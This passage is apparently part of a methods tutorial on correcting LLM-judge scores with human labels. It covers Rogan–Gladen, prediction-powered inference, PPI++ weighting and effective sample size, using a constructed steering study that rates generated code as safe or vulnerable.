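Prompts can also depend on each other. A researcher might write five functions and make ten versions of each by changing the table and column names. If steering fixes all ten versions of one function and changes nothing else, McNemar's test on the 50 prompts gives $p = 0.002$. But steering has succeeded on only one function out of five, which is weak evidence that it would help with a sixth.

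The researcher should then resample whole templates, or use a standard error that allows for the clustering. If $D_{it}$ is the difference for prompt $i$ in template $t$, and there are $N$ prompts altogether, that standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_t \left(\sum_i (D_{it} - \bar D)\right)^2}$$

The inner sum is large when the results for a template's prompts all move in the same direction, so shared successes widen the interval. If the results vary independently, the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

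This adjustment needs a reasonable number of templates. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single success rate with grouped questions and found that, on small datasets, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true rate less often than they should. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate did better. The sign-flip test can also treat each template's average as one observation, but with five templates its smallest possible two-sided $p$ is 2/32, or 0.063. Even if steering improved every template, the researcher would need at least six templates to get $p$ below 0.05, however many versions of each function the model completed.

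## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A spot-check shows how often a judge is wrong. The same human labels can correct the safe rate, which helps when a study has too many outputs for people to read.

Take a constructed study in which a model completes 200 prompts, once without steering and once with it. The judge passes 40% of the baseline arm and 75% of the steered arm, a gain of 35 percentage points. A person then labels both outputs for 40 randomly chosen prompts:

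| Human label and judge's label (constructed counts) | Baseline arm | Steered arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the judge passes it | 14 | 24 |
| Safe, but the judge fails it | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerable, but the judge passes it | 1 | 6 |
| Vulnerable, and the judge fails it | 24 | 10 |

The judge's two mistakes in the baseline arm cancel. Its six mistakes in the steered arm all make steering look better than it is.

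### Inverting the error formula

The observed safe rate $q$ depends on the true rate $p$ and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving the earlier formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges.

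In the steered arm, the judge passed all 24 safe outputs and failed 10 of the 16 vulnerable ones, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.625. The corrected safe rate is (0.75 + 0.625 − 1)/0.625 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the baseline arm, so the corrected gain is 20 percentage points instead of 35.

This correction only works if the judge's error rates are estimated separately for each arm. Suppose the person had labelled only baseline outputs and used those error rates for both arms. The corrected rate for the steered arm would have been 0.79 and the gain 39 points, which is further from the truth than the 35 points given by the uncorrected judge scores.

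*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme example from real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. A judge based on Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's Youden index, $Se+Sp-1$, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

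The index is also the denominator of the correction, so a weak judge makes the corrected rate unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and a chance difference of two percentage points in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten. The formula can also give impossible rates. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge passed 98.6% of the code in one arm, and correcting that figure with the error rates from their 142 hand-labelled samples gives a safe rate of about 116%.

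The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about $q$. With $n$ judged outputs, and human labels for $m_1$ safe and $m_0$ vulnerable ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

More judge labels shrink only the first term. In the steered arm, the second term is the largest because the specificity estimate comes from only 16 vulnerable outputs. The third is zero because the judge passed all 24 safe outputs, but 24 outputs are too few to show that its sensitivity is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds one success and one failure to each error-rate estimate and adjusts the observed rate similarly.

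With these adjustments, the 95% interval for the steered arm runs from 0.39 to 0.79. A Wilson interval from the 40 human labels alone runs from 0.45 to 0.74, so the corrected judge scores give a less precise estimate here than the human labels do.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives how accurate a judge must be for correction to help, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the corrected estimate beats the human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. At 90%, the corrected estimate is better only if the true rate is between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

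### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Write $f_i$ for the judge's label and $y_i$ for the human label, where 1 means safe. The true safe rate is the average human label over all the outputs the study could have drawn, and it splits into two parts:

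$$E[y] = E[f] + E[y - f]$$

The first part is the judge's average, which the study can estimate from all $N$ outputs. The second is the average gap between the human and the judge, which it can estimate from the $n$ outputs that have both labels:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} (y_i - f_i)$$

If the labelled outputs are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is. In the steered arm, the judge wrongly passed six of the 40 labelled outputs, so the gap is −6/40 = −0.15 and the corrected rate is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. In the baseline arm, the gap is zero and the rate stays at 0.40.

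For the gain, the same method works on the difference between the two arms for each prompt. Let $D^H$ be this difference in human labels and $D^J$ the difference in the judge's. The squared standard error of the corrected gain is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(D^H)}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\text{Var}(D^H - D^J)$$

The first term would remain even if a person labelled every prompt. The second comes from labelling only some of them, and it is small when the judge's mistakes are rare or nearly constant.

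Suppose the person found 12 gains and three losses among the 40 prompts. The judge found 18 gains and three losses, and they agreed on 11 of the gains and all the losses. Over all 200 prompts, the judge found 87 gains and 17 losses. Simple normal-approximation intervals are then:

| Labels used (constructed data) | Gain from steering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 200 prompts | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
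| Human alone, 40 prompts | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Both, prediction-powered | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

The interval computed from the judge's labels alone is the narrowest, but it excludes the corrected gain. Steering still seems to help in this example, but by perhaps half as much as estimated from the judge's labels.

### Giving a poor judge less weight

If the judge is nearly random, adding its labels and then correcting them only adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight $\lambda$ to prevent this:

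$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

The weighted estimate starts from the average human label and adds the difference between the judge's overall pass rate and its pass rate in the labelled sample, multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the researcher can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance.

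For yes-or-no labels, the best weight in the version used here is the share of truly safe code among outputs the judge passes, minus the share among outputs it fails. This interpretation is based on *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In the steered arm, the weight is 24/30 − 0/10 = 0.80. It would be zero for a judge whose labels are unrelated to the code. The best weight for the gain in the constructed study is 0.69, which gives an estimate of 0.21 and an interval of 0.08 to 0.34.

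However, the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. Eyre and Madras (*Regression for the Mean*, 2024) found that when labels are scarce, the weighted method can do worse than using the human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed scores, the method helps only above a minimum number of labels and always hurts if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores.

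Arawjo's package evalstats is meant to limit this harm. It resamples the labelled outputs 800 times and calculates the share of resamples in which the estimated weight is at least 0.5. It then pulls the weight towards that share, strongly when there are few labels and less as more are added. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the weight. These adjustments reduce power somewhat when the judge is very good.

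### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They simulated studies in which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of 2,000 outputs. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the weighted method.

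Another test used human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random tenth of the human labels (40 to 50). For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% interval did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits. The weighted method's coverage was close to 90%, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the human labels alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges were too weak to add precision.

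*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours Rogan–Gladen for a different reason: it still works if the true share of safe outputs differs between the human-labelled set and the rest. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7, and half of the study's outputs are safe. The judge passes 60% of them. If the human labels come from an older set in which 75% of outputs are safe, the judge also passes 75% of that set, so the average gap between its scores and the human labels is zero. Prediction-powered inference would leave the study's rate at 60%, while Rogan–Gladen would correct it to 50%.

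This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets. This is the most doubtful assumption in a steering experiment, because steering changes the code. Labelling a random sample from each arm avoids the problem, and prediction-powered inference is then the better choice.

Correcting judge scores with human labels does not make every comparison reliable. In Fiedler's biology example, Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to 53 points, too wide to be useful. The weighted prediction-powered estimate correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead, but put its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim and reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with their uncertainty.

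### False findings from uncorrected scores

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people, then run statistical tests on its labels as if people had assigned them. In the constructed study, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human labels is 0.80 when the 80 human-labelled outputs from both arms are pooled, but the judge's labels overstate the gain by 15 points because its mistakes differ between the arms.

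Arawjo simulated how often this practice produces a false positive. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the false-positive rate, but not to the intended 5%. In one setting with a strong bias that differed between groups, the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was high, around 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures. This is probably because a small bias is more likely to be statistically significant when the judge's scores are less noisy. With prediction-powered correction, the false-positive rate averaged 4.7% across all 5,420 settings in this set of simulations.

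Arawjo also tested nine corrected hypothesis tests on numerical scores under many other kinds of bias. Correction lowered the average false-positive rates from 15–17% to 4–5%. On scores from real judges, it lowered the rates from 57–97% to 4–6%. The uncorrected rates come from a deliberately hard case, in which a different judge scored each group.

Arawjo used 860 real essays by students learning English to show how a careful researcher could be misled. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had given each topic a similar average score, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference between topics ($p = 0.47$). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six language models from different providers. On 30 random essays per topic, these averages agreed with the raters' scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66, which is "substantial" agreement on a common scale.

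The judges' scores nevertheless differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), and three of the six pairwise differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This was mainly because the judges overrated essays on being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06. When Arawjo corrected the test with the 30 human scores per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant ($p = 0.31$).

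He repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of the 30 essays. The corrected analysis produced a publishable false finding 3.7% of the time, meaning that both the overall test and at least one pairwise comparison were significant. Using only the human scores gave the same rate.

Judge bias can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, new instructions improved a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The judge gave longer text higher scores, so its estimate of the improvement was −0.08 points. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per condition gave an estimate of 1.43 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

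### How many human labels the judge is worth

The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers can use it to plan the mix of human and machine labels for a given budget. With $n$ human labels among $N$ judged items, it is

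$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. When arms are compared on the same prompts, $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences $D^J$ and $D^H$.

With 1,000 judged items and a squared correlation of 0.4, 50 human labels give the same precision as 50/(1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or about 81, human labels without the judge. The judge therefore saves roughly 31 human labels. Judging a million items would raise the figure only to 83, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. In the constructed steering study, the squared correlation is 0.57, and the 40 labelled prompts give the same precision as about 73 without the judge.

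Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge scores and human labels, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no labels. He considers a judge not worth using if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

A study as small as Dubovikov's, with 18 prompts, should use human labels throughout, because the correction would save very little labelling. Suppose he labelled 15 prompts in every arm and the judge's squared correlation was a fairly good 0.6. The effective sample size would be 15/(1 − 0.6 × 3/18), or about 16.7. Labelling the last three prompts in all four arms would take only 12 more completions, raise the sample size to 18 and remove the need for a correction. Labelling only nine prompts would give an effective sample size of about 13. evalstats also does not apply the correction to fewer than 50 items.

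### Conditions for a valid correction

As with a spot-check, the human-labelled outputs must be a random sample from each arm, with the same prompts in every arm if the comparison is paired. In the constructed study, a person who checked only the steered outputs that the judge had marked as failing would have agreed with every label. The estimated gap between the judge's and the human's labels would have been zero, so the correction would not have removed any of the false gain of 35 points.

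Tuning the judge on these outputs would probably make the correction too small, and Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as a violation.

Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per arm and sets a minimum of 15. Even with that many, the judge may match the human on every labelled output, and the formula will then treat the judge as perfect. For this case he suggests adding two invented outputs to each arm's labelled set, one where the judge wrongly passes the code and one where it wrongly fails it, and disclosing them. The two errors cancel, so the estimated gap between judge and human stays at zero, but its uncertainty does not.

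### When the human labels are wrong

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and leaves modelling disagreement to future work. Shi and colleagues' raters disputed some fixes, which shows that this assumption can fail for code.

The correction estimates the safe rate this labeller would have reported after reading every output. If the labeller and the judge both pass a half-protected query, the gap between their labels is zero and the mistake stays in the result. If the labeller mislabels 5% of safe and 5% of vulnerable outputs in both arms, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 18 on average.

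Arawjo notes that the method does not need perfect raters, but that the quality of each label matters more when there are few labels. In the constructed study, each wrong label in the steered arm moves the corrected gain by 2.5 points, because each of the 40 labeled outputs represents five of the arm's 200.

The correction also depends on who does the labelling. If a second reader agreed about the baseline outputs but labelled only four of the six disputed steered outputs as vulnerable, the corrected gain would be 25 points instead of 20. The confidence interval around either figure does not account for this disagreement between readers.
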